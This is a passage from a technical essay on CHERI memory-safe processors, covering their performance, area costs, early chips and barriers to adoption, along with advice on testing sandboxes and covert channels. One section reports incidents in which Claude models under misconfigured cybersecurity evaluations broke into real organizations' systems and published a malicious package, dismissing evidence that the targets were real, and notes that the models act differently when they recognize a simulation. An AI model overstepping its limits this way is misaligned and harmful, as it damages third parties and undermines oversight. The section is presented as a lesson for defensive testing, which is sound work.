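The engineers estimated without a chip that CHERI, combined with existing defenses, would have prevented around 43% of the vulnerabilities reported to Microsoft in 2019. They expected further work on freed memory to raise this to almost 70%. Processor speed doesn't affect these estimates, but it does affect adoption. The engineers observed that security features rarely become widespread if they slow programs by more than 5%.

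Measurements on Morello gave only a rough idea of CHERI's speed. In *Recent advances in CHERI enhancing stability, maturity, and accessibility*, Lindsay and Shaw explain that Arm had to add CHERI to an existing design, the Neoverse N1, because time and money were limited. Arm did not widen the memory connections to match the larger pointers or extend the branch predictor to predict a capability's bounds. It also could not verify the hardware as thoroughly as a commercial chip.

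Lindsay and Shaw work for Codasip, which sells CHERI processor designs, so they have a reason to blame slow results on Morello. They report an average overhead of 3.8% in recent benchmarks. *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* (2026) reports outside measurements of Morello, where loading a capability took 4.46 cycles, compared with 4.00 for an ordinary load. The larger pointers also halve the effective size of the cache for programs that use mostly pointers. A better chip might remove the extra delay, but it would need a larger cache to make up for the lost space.

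Morello's users had problems beyond speed. *Biting the CHERI bullet* (Faily, 2025) presents a 12-month evaluation of CHERI for UK defense. Lindsay and Shaw summarize feedback from its 15 teams as concerns about stability, maturity and accessibility. They argue that newer software, processors and standards have addressed many of these concerns. Repeating the study on newer hardware could test that claim.

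### ICENI, CHERI-Mocha and the area of a small core

The first commercial CHERI chips are much smaller than Morello. CHERIoT is a version of CHERI for microcontrollers, the simple processors inside appliances and industrial equipment. In March 2026 SCI Semiconductor received its first CHERIoT chips, called ICENI, which run at up to 250 megahertz. Most CHERIoT work until then had used software simulators or programmable chips. David Chisnall, a co-founder of SCI, said in his announcement on the CHERIoT project's website that software from the simulators "should just work" on ICENI.

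Extra protection takes up space on a chip. Orensanz Martinez (2026), in *CHERI Mocha*, gives figures for Ibex, a small open-source processor core:

| Version of Ibex | Area in thousands of gates |
|---|---|
| Plain core | 57 |
| With ordinary memory protection | 81 |
| With CHERIoT | 90 |

CHERIoT adds 33 thousand gates to the plain core. The resulting core has only 9 thousand more gates (about 11%) than one with ordinary memory protection. This percentage doesn't carry over to a server processor, where caches and other parts take up much more of the chip.

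Larger CHERI systems also need memory for the tags. The design that Schmitz and colleagues simulate has a one-bit tag for each 16 bytes (128 bits) of data, so the tags need 1/128 of the protected memory, or about 0.78%. For 8 gigabytes of memory, that is 64 megabytes.

CHERI-Mocha is a larger, open-source design that can run Linux. Its developer, lowRISC, released a first version in March 2026 that runs in a simulator or on a programmable chip (lowRISC, 2026). The design still needs more features, verification and performance work, and funding continues until 2028. lowRISC is looking for partners to manufacture it.

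OpenTitan (2026), an open-source hardware security project, plans optional CHERIoT support in its next security chip, Earl Grey 2. The current Earl Grey ships in Chromebooks, so its successor could bring CHERI into ordinary computers, though only in a small supporting chip. The matrix evaluator needs a server and a GPU, but ICENI is a microcontroller and CHERI-Mocha is not yet a chip.

### Barriers to adoption and commercial interests

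CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* (2026) found that most users were still evaluating CHERI, building prototypes or running early pilots. Software was advancing faster than hardware. The main barriers were:

- too few production chips
- incompatible development tools
- a shortage of skilled people
- gaps in safety and security certification
- unfinished standards
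- limited commercial demand

Interim results in Finney (2026), in *CHERI Adoption Programme*, also listed Linux-capable chips and examples of practical uses among the things still missing.

An earlier UK government study, DSIT's *CHERI adoption and diffusion research* (2024), concluded that many of the barriers to adopting CHERI were economic. Chip makers won't produce hardware without software to run on it, programmers won't write software for hardware that doesn't exist, and customers don't ask for either. The study predicted that CHERI would appear first in small embedded devices because their processors are simpler and cheaper, and ICENI and Earl Grey 2 fit that prediction.

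Most of the people who publish figures about CHERI's progress have a stake in it. The UK government has funded CHERI's development and paid for the 2026 assessment. Industry funds the CHERI Alliance, which ran the assessment and exists to speed up adoption. The assessment's finding that adoption is at an early stage is more believable because it goes against these interests. The Alliance describes the new chip as production hardware in *ICENI*, an article promoting it.

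SCI also needs to attract investors. It raised £5 million in September 2026, according to Tech.eu's *SCI Semiconductor raises £5M to ramp up production of memory-safe chips* (2026), and its chief executive called demand overwhelming. The company had more than £2 million in orders and £7.7 million in government contracts, which suggests that it still depends heavily on public money.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

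Good hardware doesn't help if the deployed sandbox differs from the one that engineers tested. The deployed sandbox may run an older version of the hypervisor, as Arrakis did for more than a year, or have a connection that nobody intended.

A misconfiguration left some cybersecurity tests of Anthropic's Claude models connected to the internet, although the instructions stated that the models had no internet access. An outside partner had built the tests, each of which gave a model a fictional scenario and asked it to retrieve a secret from a target machine. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 2026) disclosed that models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during these tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) added a fourth incident.

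The incidents involved seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work. In the most serious, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. An internal research model broke into other organizations' accounts and stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also attacked real systems.

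The instructions described the sandbox that the testers meant to build, but the actual environments had no network barrier for the models to defeat. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, but it also faults the models for dismissing evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic's August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), distinguishes these cases from AISI's test, in which the testers deliberately allowed internet access.

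Finding the mistake afterwards took much longer than testing the connection would have. The fourth incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic identified it in August. Its first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, had missed it. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and selected 9.2 million (2%) for Claude to review more closely. It found no further incidents of similar severity.

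Anthropic then recreated parts of the incidents in a simulation. In one exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the results to the real world. A better simulation would still leave that doubt, because a model that recognizes the simulation might behave differently outside it.

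### Cheap tests and production measurements

Engineers who rely on emulators can reply that an emulator is still worth using despite these gaps, as long as the tests are repeated later. An emulator lets them stop a program at any instruction, inspect all of memory, and repeat the same run exactly. They can change a cache size in gem5-CHERI by editing a setting, or correct a faulty rule before anyone manufactures a chip. Microsoft's early review and the 25,180 programming-error tests would have been much harder if each change had needed new hardware.

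A failure in an emulator is more informative than a pass. If a candidate program reads another compartment's memory on a simple emulated processor, either the design or the emulator is wrong, and a design flaw would remain on a faster chip. A pass is evidence only about the parts of the system that the emulator includes.

QEMU still needs to be tested with escape attempts on production servers, using the same accelerator, machine type and devices that candidates will use. The operator should turn on the option that rejects unlabeled parts before starting. Results from software emulation can't replace this test, because the guest runs through different code.

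Testers can check for leaks by running a sender and a receiver on the production chip with all its defenses on. Suppose the receiver guesses 10,000 random bits and gets exactly half right, as expected by chance. The true success rate is then probably between 49% and 51%. At 51%, the capacity formula for covert channels gives about 0.00029 bits per signal, so leaking a 256-bit key at 100 signals a second would take about two and a half hours. If the receiver gets half of a million guesses right, the likely range narrows to between 49.9% and 50.1%, and leaking the key at 50.1% would take about 10 days.

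The smaller test would be enough for a candidate that runs for one minute, if the only worry were that it could leak a whole key at that signaling rate. A better receiver might still detect a leak that the testers' receiver missed, so the testers should repeat the test with different receivers and on each processor model.

Showing that CHERI is mature would require tests by people who don't sell it. They could run the same 25,180 tests on ICENI and later chips where the software allows, measure the slowdown on customers' own programs, and publish any hardware faults they find. A server operator would also need leak tests with several cores running at once, which gem5-CHERI can't yet simulate.

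The operator should test the deployed sandbox by trying to connect to the network from inside it, including in environments that a partner supplies, and should repeat the test after every change. To check that the test works, the operator should briefly open the network with no candidate running and confirm that the test detects this.
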